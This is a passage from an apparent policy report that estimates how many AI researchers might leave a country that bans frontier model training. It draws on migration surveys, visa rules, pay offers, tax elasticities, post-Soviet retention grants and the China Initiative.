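China scored low overall, but about 53 per cent of respondents with a first degree from China thought they might move there, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The United States scored above 50 per cent regardless of the respondent's country of origin.

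The survey answers probably overstate how many people would move. If 53 per cent of China-educated researchers each had at least a one in four chance of moving to China, and judged their chances correctly, at least 13 per cent would have moved there within three years. In the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019, 10 per cent of Chinese-origin researchers in America moved there within six years. The comparison is rough, because many of the survey's respondents lived outside America and the pandemic soon closed China's borders. But people seem to have named places they liked as well as places they were likely to move to.

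Visas mattered less than work in these choices. When asked what they would consider in a move, 91 per cent of respondents chose professional opportunities, 79 per cent lifestyle and culture, 66 per cent the political climate and 60 per cent personal relations. Just under half chose ease of immigration. Immigration difficulties in the country where they lived were chosen by 24 per cent of all respondents, and by about 40 per cent of those in the United States who appeared to be foreign.

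For researchers who train frontier models, a national ban would damage professional opportunities, the factor that almost everyone in the survey chose. Researchers who work on other kinds of AI would keep most of their opportunities, but the survey does not distinguish the two groups. It also cannot show how respondents would rank a country that had banned their work, because no country had done so.

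Only 21 of the survey's respondents lived in China, so the 16 per cent who complained about visas there amount to three people. The survey also predates the rise of Chinese frontier companies. Kevin Xu, who founded the investment firm Interconnected Capital, argues that a job at DeepSeek can now match one at OpenAI in prestige and prospects, according to Báo Mới. Five years ago the choice was between companies such as Google and Tencent.

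### How many doctoral graduates stay

Records of where people went are better evidence than their plans. The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites data running to 2018 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, and the rate showed no sign of falling. Sheehan and Zhuang found a slightly lower rate of 87 per cent over the six years from 2019, though their group also included established professors and company staff.

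*Skilled and Mobile* reports a CSET survey of 254 recent graduates of leading American AI doctoral programmes. Among those who chose to leave the country, 58 per cent cited job opportunities abroad as highly relevant to the decision, 57 per cent cited family and friends, and a third cited the American immigration system. An easier visa might have kept some of this third, but it would not have removed family reasons for leaving.

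These stay rates leave out students who never came to America. A careers officer at Tsinghua told the Financial Times that about 20 per cent of the university's engineering graduates now apply to American doctoral programmes, down from about 50 per cent before the pandemic, according to 이's *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 '귀환 가속'*. One officer's estimate is weak evidence, but it fits the conference data, in which most of China's gain came from people who never left.

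### The $100,000 fee and the student rules

On 19 September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which had cost employers between $2,000 and $5,000. The fee applied mainly to people hired from outside the United States. Existing H-1B holders were exempt, and students who moved to an H-1B without leaving the country could largely avoid the fee, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again*. Many foreign AI researchers take that path, so the fee was a smaller barrier to them than it might appear. It would be a bigger barrier to a laboratory hiring an experienced researcher from Paris or Beijing.

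Courts have blocked the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Boston ruled in June 2026 for 20 states that had challenged the fee. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in July. Trump extended the fee for a year in September, but on 30 September a judge in California stopped the agencies from enforcing it because they had skipped the required public consultation. The government appealed on 9 October. Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 through the normal rule-making process. The original fee was still blocked at the end of November.

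The effects measured so far are slight and hard to interpret. About 57,000 Indians received new H-1B approvals last year, 28 per cent fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*. If "last year" means fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, almost all of the fall came before the $100,000 fee. Many of these workers are also employed by Indian technology-services companies and are not AI researchers. Legal uncertainty seems to deter some employers. Davies and Mochernak (2026), in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty*, found schools hesitating to recruit abroad even while the fee was blocked, though a frontier AI laboratory could pay it far more easily than a school district.

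In October 2026 the government also suspended eight companies, including Microsoft, from PERM, a programme employers use to sponsor workers for green cards, and stopped processing their pending applications. Financial Express reports that Microsoft had filed more PERM applications than any other company in the year's data to June. The suspension leaves temporary visas in place, but staff will stay on them for longer and so remain subject to the 60-day deadline if they lose their jobs.

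In November 2026, US courts blocked two restrictions on foreign students. The first was a rule published in July that would have limited most of them to four years unless they applied for more time. American doctorates often take longer than that. A judge struck the rule down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026). The next day another judge suspended guidance that had barred foreign students from internships their degree did not require, as Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) describes. Internships are a common way for doctoral students to get into company laboratories, so this restriction could have hurt AI research more than the four-year limit.

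Both rules covered students of every nationality. Chinese students also face the older limits on graduates with ties to military-linked institutions. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but three months later Trump spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

### China's recruitment abroad

Reports that China struggles to attract foreign scientists often rest on the 30-to-1 ratio in Carnegie's NeurIPS data. Many draw on a New York Times article of 6 October 2026 by Zeyi Yang, which The Straits Times reprinted. The article's summary compares Chinese researchers working on AI in America in 2025 with people in China who had made "the opposite journey". That phrase is easy to misread as a count of moves made that year.

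Carnegie infers nationality from the country of a researcher's first degree, so some of the roughly 40 "US-origin" researchers in China are probably Chinese people who went to college in America and then returned home. China would then have attracted even fewer foreigners than the ratio implies.

Three headhunters told the Financial Times that they had helped thirty-odd AI researchers move from the United States to China in the 12 months to April 2026, up from single digits the year before. The increase may partly reflect Chinese companies using recruiters more, and the count omits everyone who moved without one. It is also small compared with the several thousand China-educated NeurIPS authors in the United States.

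Chinese companies have given some of these recruits more authority than they had in the United States. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead basic research in its AI division and report directly to the chief executive. Tencent put Yao Shunyu in charge of its large language models and the computing systems behind them. An American ban would make such offers more attractive, because no researcher, however senior, could run a frontier project in the United States.

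China's offer to foreigners includes the K visa, introduced in October 2025 for young graduates in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. But the 2019 survey suggests that admission was never the main difficulty. Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that China's barriers to recruiting AI talent were professional, cultural and political, and a visa addresses none of these. Xu's comparison of DeepSeek and OpenAI suggests that the professional barrier has fallen most since then.

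Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, told CNN that Chinese universities regard the changes in America as "a gift from Trump" that will help them recruit. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner, but ten people from all of science over half a year are too few to establish a trend.

### Who could be admitted where

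In the model of departures, the admitted share *a* depends heavily on nationality. It is close to 1 for Chinese citizens, who can return to China without a visa. But some China-educated researchers have become American citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so they would need permission to live there like any other foreigner.

Researchers from other countries could apply for China's K visa or an ordinary work permit, and a well-known machine-learning specialist with an offer from a Chinese company would probably get one. Few have shown interest. Of the leading researchers now working in America, 36 per cent are China-educated. If the survey's answers held for the whole group, 53 per cent of the China-educated and 5 per cent of the rest would name China as a possible destination, or about 22 per cent overall. Nearly nine in ten of those naming China would be China-educated. They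 would only be considering China, and the record since 2019 suggests that far fewer would go.

For most others, Britain, Canada and continental Europe are more plausible destinations. Britain's Global Talent visa has no annual limit and requires no job offer, though most applicants need the endorsement of a body such as the Royal Society. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas, and applications reached the limit within two days. The European Union's Blue Card requires a job with a salary above a set threshold, which few AI companies would have trouble meeting. Switzerland, named by a quarter of the survey's respondents, limits the number of permits for people from outside Europe.

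Demand for Canada's permits shows how quickly people with insecure visas can respond to an offer, but not that 10,000 people moved, since a permit costs little and is useful as insurance. Such a scheme could let a researcher on an H-1B who lost a frontier AI job to a ban stay in North America instead of going home. Canada would have reason to reopen it if it wanted to help the United States keep talent out of China.

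Researchers admitted to Britain or Canada would still be short of compute unless they joined a laboratory with a foreign owner rich enough to rent or build data centres. If the ban also covered American companies' operations abroad, Google could not be that owner.

Seniority matters as well as nationality. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, who says elite researchers and founders may still have the networks and money to move, while students, mid-career engineers and early-stage entrepreneurs may find it harder. Li expects tacit knowledge to stop moving as a result.

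Secrecy also makes it harder for company staff to move. Visas for exceptional talent favor applicants with a public record of papers, prizes and citations. Unlike professors, many frontier engineers lack such a record because their employers keep their work confidential. An engineer who spent four years getting a secret training run to work might need a job offer from a company that already knows about that work, most likely another frontier developer.

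## Pay offers, taxes and grants to stay

In 2025 the frontier AI developers offered large sums to hire one another's engineers. Most of these offers were made within the United States, so they provide little evidence of how much pay affects moves between countries. Tax studies are more useful because a tax change alters take-home pay for thousands of people at once, whether or not they were thinking of moving. Money can also keep researchers at home, as Western donors tried to do in the former Soviet Union.

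### The 2025 contest for AI staff

In mid-2025 Meta tried to hire from competitors to staff its new superintelligence laboratory. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) cites a Wired report of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. At least ten of these offers reportedly went to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership posts. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had exaggerated the sums. He said that only a small group of leaders received very large offers and that Altman was making counter-offers to keep people.

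Nobody outside these companies knows what most recruits earn. The social media post that shared the leaked list of 44 laboratory members put their pay at $10 million to $100 million a year, NDTV reported, but the figures look like guesses.

Seven of the 11 recruits whom Zuckerberg named in June 2025 came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company, according to eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division*. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in the two months to late July. These figures do not give an acceptance rate, because people who turned Meta down had little reason to announce it. As far as the reports show, all 11 recruits changed employer without changing country.

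A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Meta can keep the same house and the children's school. If companies had to offer so much to recruit from a nearby competitor, a foreign company might have to offer more to someone who would also have to emigrate. Despite these offers, some OpenAI employees doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta.

Noam Shazeer's career suggests that even a large payment can keep a researcher only briefly. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. He left Google in 2021 after the company refused to release a chatbot, and founded Character.AI. In 2024 Google spent about $2.7 billion on a deal to license the start-up's technology and bring back Shazeer and part of his team. Less than two years later he left again to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam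 Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026).

His departure in 2021 resembles a small-scale reaction to a ban, since his employer blocked work he wanted to pursue. He could continue that work in the same country by starting a company, but a national ban would rule that out for frontier training.

### Recruits who stayed in Zurich

Employers sometimes hire researchers without requiring them to emigrate. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind before they set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. In June 2025 all three joined Meta. Beyer said he would stay in Zurich and denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus, The Decoder reported.

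A foreign company could try the same in a country with a national ban. It could open an office in San Francisco, where engineers would plan training runs for data centres overseas. A ban that covered only territory and companies might not stop this, because the training would take place abroad and no domestic company would carry it out. American export controls might restrict such work if the employer were Chinese, but a company from a friendlier country would face fewer obstacles. Know-how could reach a foreign laboratory this way without raising the count of departures.

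### Chinese offers in 2026

Chinese companies have mostly tried to bring people to China. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff, Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter, quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, California, where Meta is based, according to Mint. Some of his clients let him promise salaries that match or exceed what recruits earn in Silicon Valley, and living costs are lower in China.

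Local governments add their own incentives. Shenzhen advertises tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees. Shanghai's Pudong district offers up to about $14.7 million in project funding for top young scientists and engineers, and another Shanghai district pays living allowances of up to nearly $300,000.

Headhunters benefit from advertising how well their clients pay, and only some of Sun's clients go this far. American companies still generally pay much more than their Chinese competitors and have shorter working hours. Many of the returnees Mint interviewed gave reasons unrelated to salary. Jeff Li, who had worked at Microsoft near Seattle, moved to a Beijing technology company at the end of 2021. He had felt confined to engineering jobs in America and was afraid to travel in case his visa did not let him back in. A pharmaceutical researcher wanted to be near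 ageing parents. Matching American salaries would remove one reason to stay in the United States, but people like Li had already left without matching pay.

### What taxes show about migration

Individual pay offers are poor evidence of how people respond to money, because companies make them to people they already think they can hire, so economists have studied taxes instead. They measure the response with a migration elasticity, the percentage change in the number of people in a place when take-home pay there rises by one per cent. If a country cuts its top tax rate from 50 to 45 per cent, its highest earners keep $55 instead of $50 from every extra $100, a rise of 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, the number of them living there would eventually rise by 10 per cent.

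Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used American and European patent records since 1977 to track where inventors lived. They compared "superstars", the top 1 per cent by the number and quality of their patents, with less successful inventors in the same country, who are less affected by top tax rates. The elasticity of the number of superstars in a country to the net-of-tax rate was about 1 for foreigners and 0.03 for those living in their own country.

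In *Taxation and international mobility of superstars*, Kleven, Landais and Saez (2013) found a similar gap among professional footballers in 14 European countries, with an elasticity of about 1 for foreign players and 0.15 for domestic ones. They also found that low taxes attracted the best players, who displaced weaker ones. Limited compute might likewise restrict how many researchers a laboratory can take in.

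The clearest case comes from Denmark. From June 1991, foreigners who earned above a threshold, set near the top 1 per cent of incomes, could pay a flat tax of 30 per cent for up to three years instead of the ordinary top rate of 68 per cent. *Taxation and migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) reviews this research and compares the number of foreigners above the threshold with the number just below it, who got no tax cut. The two numbers had followed the same trend for ten years before the reform. Afterwards, the number above the threshold more than doubled relative to the number below, which gives an elasticity of 1.6.

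Footballers and entertainers account for a good part of the Danish increase. Their numbers grew more than fivefold, while the number of foreigners in other well-paid work less than doubled. The elasticity for foreign inventors in Denmark was only 0.71, although this figure includes inventors who earned too little to qualify for the tax cut.

Moves within the United States are easier than moves abroad because they need no visa. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) studied star scientists, defined as the top 5 per cent of inventors, and found that their mobility between states had a long-run elasticity of 1.8 with respect to state income tax. The elasticity for company tax was 1.9, which suggests that scientists follow their employers as well as their own pay. A 2015 version of the study reported that the effect is small at first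 and grows over time.

| People studied | Where | Elasticity for foreigners or outsiders | Elasticity for natives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of inventors | Eight rich countries | about 1 | 0.03 |
| Leading footballers | 14 European countries | about 1 | 0.15 |
| Top 1% of earners | Denmark | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| All inventors, twentieth century | US states | 1.23 | 0.11 |
| Top 5% of inventors | US states | 1.8 (both groups together) | – |

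In the American row for the twentieth century, "outsiders" means inventors from another state. The Danish figure for natives covers Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years. They could claim the same tax cut if they came home, but almost none came home because of it.

Natives seem hardly to respond to tax changes, but part of the gap between their elasticity and that of foreigners arises because far more natives already live in the country. Suppose a country has 950 native researchers and 50 foreign ones, and a tax change raises take-home pay by 10 per cent. If five foreigners move in and five natives return from abroad, the number of foreigners rises by 10 per cent and the number of natives by about half of one per cent. The elasticities are 1 and 0.05, although the same number of people moved in each group. Kleven and colleagues think this effect explains at least part of the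 gap. Family, language and a pension at home probably account for some of the rest.

This arithmetic matters for AI because foreigners are a majority in American AI research, and a large group should respond less in percentage terms than a small one. But one study estimated a high elasticity, 3.4, for foreign superstar inventors in the United States after the country cut its top income tax rate in 1986, even though it already had many of them. That estimate comes from a single reform, and other changes in the American economy of the late 1980s may also have attracted inventors.

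Taxes explain very little of why some countries have many skilled foreigners and others few. Across 25 European countries and the United States, highly paid foreigners were, if anything, more common where top tax rates were higher. Belgium's top rate was 75 per cent and Bulgaria's was 25 per cent, yet highly paid foreigners made up 0.3 per cent of Belgium's population and only 0.01 per cent of Bulgaria's. The quality of jobs and institutions evidently matters much more than the tax rate. For AI researchers, access to compute probably matters in a similar way.

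### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 frontier researchers work in a country that has 350 natives and 650 foreigners among them, the same proportions as among American NeurIPS authors in 2025. Employers abroad raise take-home pay by 25 per cent, and pay at home does not change. Relative to pay abroad, home pay falls by 20 per cent, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. The implied loss is roughly:

loss = number of researchers × elasticity × fall in relative pay

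With the elasticities for superstar inventors, the country loses about two of its 350 natives (350 × 0.03 × 0.20) and 130 of its 650 foreigners (650 × 1 × 0.20). The footballers' elasticity for natives would raise the loss of natives to about ten, and the Danish elasticity for foreigners would raise the loss of foreigners to about 208. If all 1,000 researchers were natives, the country would lose six of them with the inventors' elasticity.

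The loss of 130 foreigners includes both researchers who leave and researchers who would have arrived but now go elsewhere, because the elasticity measures how many people live in a place. Most of China's gain at NeurIPS between 2019 and 2025 came about in the second way. The full effect would take years to appear.

If only Chinese companies raised their pay, and only researchers with a first degree from China responded, the calculation would cover about 360 people and give a loss of 72. All these numbers depend on the assumption that researchers react to a rise in pay abroad as inventors reacted to taxes where they lived, but Kleven and colleagues warn that elasticities do not carry over reliably from one job market or country to another. The formula is also a poor guide to offers like Meta's, because even the Danish reform only roughly doubled what high earners kept from each extra krone,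 and nobody has used a tax change to study a tenfold rise.

### Why a ban differs from a pay cut

A tax cut changes researchers' take-home pay but leaves them free to do the same work in either country, whereas a national ban could take away the work without changing pay at home. Some researchers would accept a well-paid job improving existing products and hardly notice a loss. Others would give up a large part of their income to keep training frontier models, so for them the ban would resemble a very large pay cut. Nobody has measured how many researchers belong to each group, so multiplying an elasticity by an assumed "pay cut" would give a number with no evidence behind it.

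The tax studies help identify who would be most likely to leave. Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors at multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, and that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes when their employer did more of its research there. A ban would weaken this tie to the country by ending the employer's frontier research there. Staff of foreign multinationals would be the easiest to move, since their employer could lawfully continue the project abroad.

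After an American ban on frontier training, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would no longer need people for that work, so a Chinese company recruiting in California would not have to match a $100 million offer. It would compete against the pay for permitted AI work, which might still be very high if the American companies kept selling existing models. The same Chinese budget would probably hire more people than before the ban, so pay before a ban is a poor guide to what a rival would have to spend.

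### Payments to former Soviet scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its scientists lost their pay and the means to do their work. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994. Western governments paid for programmes that created civilian jobs for weapons specialists to keep them from selling their skills to hostile states, according to the Arms Control Association. The best known was the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1992 and based in Moscow. Its members were the European Union and twelve countries, seven of them former Soviet republics, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*.

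Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure whether such payments worked. Their team surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 per cent among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among the others.

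The gap is large, but the grants may not have caused all of it. Donors chose whom to fund, and scientists who won Western money probably already had more Western contacts and better prospects elsewhere. The US State Department paid for the survey to evaluate its own programme, and recipients may have hesitated to tell researchers linked to a donor that they would work for its enemies. Ball and Gerber reported in a conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, that Russian grants did not reduce willingness to go. This suggests contact with the West mattered as well as income, though it could also mean Russian grants were too small to help.

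The survey also missed the scientists who caused most concern, those in the nuclear weapons laboratories, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. Ball and Gerber report that, among the scientists surveyed, those with experience of weapons research were neither more nor less likely than others to consider moving. Respondents were asked about working in their own field in those countries, which need not have meant building weapons.

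*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reported that few Russian weapons specialists had sold secrets by 2000, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, about 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knows how many went to countries suspected of developing such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director, wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992, when he was desperate for work.

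Willingness leads to few moves without offers from abroad, and AI researchers already get such offers from headhunters.

Payments to people could not stop every transfer of knowledge. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet states. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. An assessment of the Moscow centre from the National Academies Press warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do serious damage without mass emigration.

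Stronger evidence on grants comes from a private programme unconnected to the Moscow centre. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants qualified automatically if they had published three papers in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared scientists who just met this rule with others who just missed it because one of their three papers came out in 1987. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so later differences between them probably came from the money.

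The grants more than doubled the number of papers these scientists later published, adding an average of about five between 1994 and 2002 to the 3.5 expected without a grant. Recipients were also 40 percentage points more likely to still be publishing between 1998 and 2002 than scientists who narrowly failed to qualify, half of whom were.

The effect on emigration was weaker, and overall Ganguli found no significant change. Among scientists in Moscow who kept publishing, the grant lowered the share who moved abroad by 32 percentage points. Leaving was easier from Moscow, which had the embassies and the main international airport, so the grants had more departures to prevent there. Ganguli found no significant effect with a second method that used fewer scientists. The estimates are also imprecise because meeting the rule raised a scientist's chance of getting a grant by only 15 percentage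 points, so Ganguli had to scale up a small difference to estimate the grant's effect.

A second grant of $1,000 went to the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. The team leaders published more, but the money seems to have made emigration easier, probably because people who keep producing good work stay attractive to foreign employers. Retention payments after an AI ban could have the same side effect if they let researchers keep their frontier skills current.

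Soviet salaries had collapsed, so Soros could make 26,000 individual grants for about $13 million in total. Paying 1,000 frontier researchers $1 million each for one year would cost $1 billion. The $1 million figure is hypothetical and far below Meta's largest reported offers.

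## Plans to leave and actual departures: the China Initiative and the 2025 US science cuts

Ball and Gerber's survey measured how willing Russian scientists were to leave, but not how many left. Two recent American episodes allow a comparison of plans with departures, because there are both surveys about leaving and records of where scientists went. Between 2018 and 2022, the Justice Department investigated scientists with ties to China under the China Initiative. In 2025, the second Trump administration delayed or cancelled many research grants. Both measures made an American career riskier without outlawing any research, and visa restrictions in the same years also pushed foreign scientists away.

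### What the China Initiative did

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in autumn 2018 to counter economic espionage, and he named universities among the places at risk (Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen, usually over links with Chinese institutions that they had not disclosed in federal grant applications.

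The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The Justice Department announced the end of the China Initiative on 23 February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Thorp, the editor of the *Science* journals, concluded that the initiative had produced little or no evidence of trade secrets reaching China.

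The NIH ran a parallel campaign. In August 2018 its director asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions had come under investigation, about 90 per cent of them over links with China. Some lost their grants or their jobs.

The few hundred cases directly affected only a small part of American science. If the campaign changed where scientists worked, it did so mainly by frightening people investigators had never contacted.

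### How many scientists left

Xie and colleagues tracked scientists' moves by the addresses on their papers, as the studies of stem-cell researchers had done. They searched a publication database for authors with any of 832 common Chinese surnames. They counted scientists as having left for China if their first paper listed an American address and their later papers listed a Chinese address but no American one. The method misses people who stopped publishing after they moved and women who took a non-Chinese surname on marriage.

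A 2023 study in *PNAS* counted 370 scientists who moved to China in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. In engineering and computer science, the numbers were 77, 196 and 298. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives figures for moves to all countries, which rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 per cent.

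SCCEI also reports that departures increased by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, but they had already been rising for years, so this figure does not measure the programme's effect. Moves to China grew by about 14 per cent a year from 2010 to 2018 and by about 12 per cent a year from 2018 to 2021. At the earlier growth rate, about 1,580 scientists would have moved in 2021, slightly more than did. If the number had instead kept rising by 87 people a year, it would have been about 1,320, roughly 170 fewer than actually moved.

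The programme's effect may have been larger than either estimate. The pandemic made travel to China very difficult in 2020 and 2021, which could have prevented or delayed departures that the investigations would otherwise have caused. Papers also appear months or years after a move, so the data, which end in 2021, would miss most people who left because of Chen's arrest. Growth in departures among engineers and computer scientists rose a little, from about 12 to 15 per cent a year.

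Xie and colleagues describe the number who returned to China as "very small" compared with the population of Chinese-origin scientists in America, but give no percentage. Students from China earned 5,730 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, more than twice the number of Chinese-descent scientists who left America for any country in 2021.

### What Chinese American scientists said

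Xie and colleagues also worked with the Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit founded in response to Chen's case, to survey 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them. The 72 per cent reported as not feeling safe as researchers included 51 per cent who felt unsafe and 21 per cent who were unsure. Still, 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

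The forum sent its questionnaire through its members and through professional associations, so the response rate is unknown. Xie and colleagues warn that scientists who felt harmed by the investigations were more likely to answer, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. Both would exaggerate the results. In a smaller survey at five universities, 32 per cent of respondents had thought about moving to Asia, compared with about 46 per cent in the forum's survey.

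Nobody tracked whether the forum's respondents left, so comparing thoughts of leaving with actual departures requires data on another group. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers and found that 13 left American institutions for China or elsewhere between 2019 and 2025. Compared with the 61 per cent of the forum's respondents who had thought of leaving, this suggests that about five people thought of leaving for every one who left within six years. For departures in a single year, the ratio would be nearly thirty to one.

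### Those who stayed and those who never came

Most scientists with ties to China stayed, but their work suffered. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared 35,140 life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. After 2018 the first group published about 2 per cent fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison, and citations to those papers fell by about 10 per cent.

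The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, which suggests that Covid does not fully explain it. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were weaker or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. In interviews, several scientists said they had given up projects with Chinese partners and started on new topics. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost closed a laboratory.

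Scientists with Chinese collaborators also seem to have become more likely to emigrate after 2018, but so few left that emigration barely affected the estimates.

China doesn't appear to have gained the research that the United States lost. Fields that suffered more from the investigations grew more slowly afterwards in both countries, relative to 48 other countries, and the link was stronger for China. This is only a correlation across fields, but if work had moved from the United States to China, the fields that suffered most would have grown faster in China.

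US–China tensions affected arrivals more than departures. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) tracked students through CVs posted on ORCID, a website where academics publish their career records. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who enrolled became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so China did not gain them.

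The changes began two years before the China Initiative and also affected people it would not have targeted, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute the changes mostly to perceived hostility, a broader cause than any one policy. If they are right, the China Initiative accounts for only part of the losses measured since 2018.

### The 2025 cuts and the polls

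After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal agencies delayed or terminated grants, and the administration reshaped the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The administration says the changes are meant to restore scientific standards and reduce costs. According to an American Institute of Physics survey, nearly a fifth of physical scientists have lost federal funding since early 2025 (McKenzie, 2026, *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists*).

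In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked readers whether they were considering leaving the United States because of the disruption to science. About 1,650 people answered, and 75 per cent said yes. Of the 690 postgraduate researchers who answered, 548 (79 per cent) said yes, according to Prevención Integral's *75% of US scientists who answered Nature poll consider leaving* (2025), which reprinted part of the journal's article. News reports widely presented the result as the view of American scientists.

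*Nature* advertised the poll on its website, in its newsletter and on social media. One of its editors told Rascius (2025), in *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'*, that the respondents were not a representative sample. People who are angry or already job-hunting have more reason to answer such a poll. If scientists considering leaving were nearly eight times as likely to respond as everyone else, the poll would show 75 per cent even if the true share were only 28 per cent.

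The 28 per cent comes from a better survey. For *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur questioned 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine soon after the cuts began. They chose whom to ask, using a list they had already compiled for a study of 2,466 laboratories. But they contacted more than 13,000 people, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). The response rate was therefore about 7 per cent, and worried researchers may again have been more likely to answer.

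AAU, an association of leading research universities, reports that in a survey by Azoulay and colleagues, the share of respondents who thought they were likely to stay in the United States fell from 93 to 72 per cent in six months, with a larger fall among foreigners. The researchers seem to have asked about both dates in the same questionnaire. If so, the 93 per cent figure relies on respondents' memory, and people upset by the cuts may have remembered themselves as more settled than they were.

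### Where new physicists went

The best evidence of actual departures comes from physics. Each winter the American Institute of Physics asks the previous year's doctoral graduates where they live, and contacts their advisers if they don't reply. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of non-citizens who graduated in the 2024–25 academic year were living abroad the following winter, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. That is the largest one-year rise in about 30 years of data. Among US citizens the share was almost 12 per cent.

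In *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*, Zhang (2026) reports that the figure for citizens rose from 5 per cent for the class of 2022–23 to 9 per cent for the class of 2023–24. More than half of the rise among citizens therefore came before the graduates most affected by the 2025 cuts. Dan Gross, an economist at Duke University, told Zhang that some earlier years had come close to the 2025 level and that he would need another year or two of data to be sure. The AIP did not ask why people had left.

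Many graduates would have gone abroad even without the cuts. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) reports the usual long-run loss. The AIP also counts a graduate on a two-year research post in Germany the same as one who has emigrated permanently.

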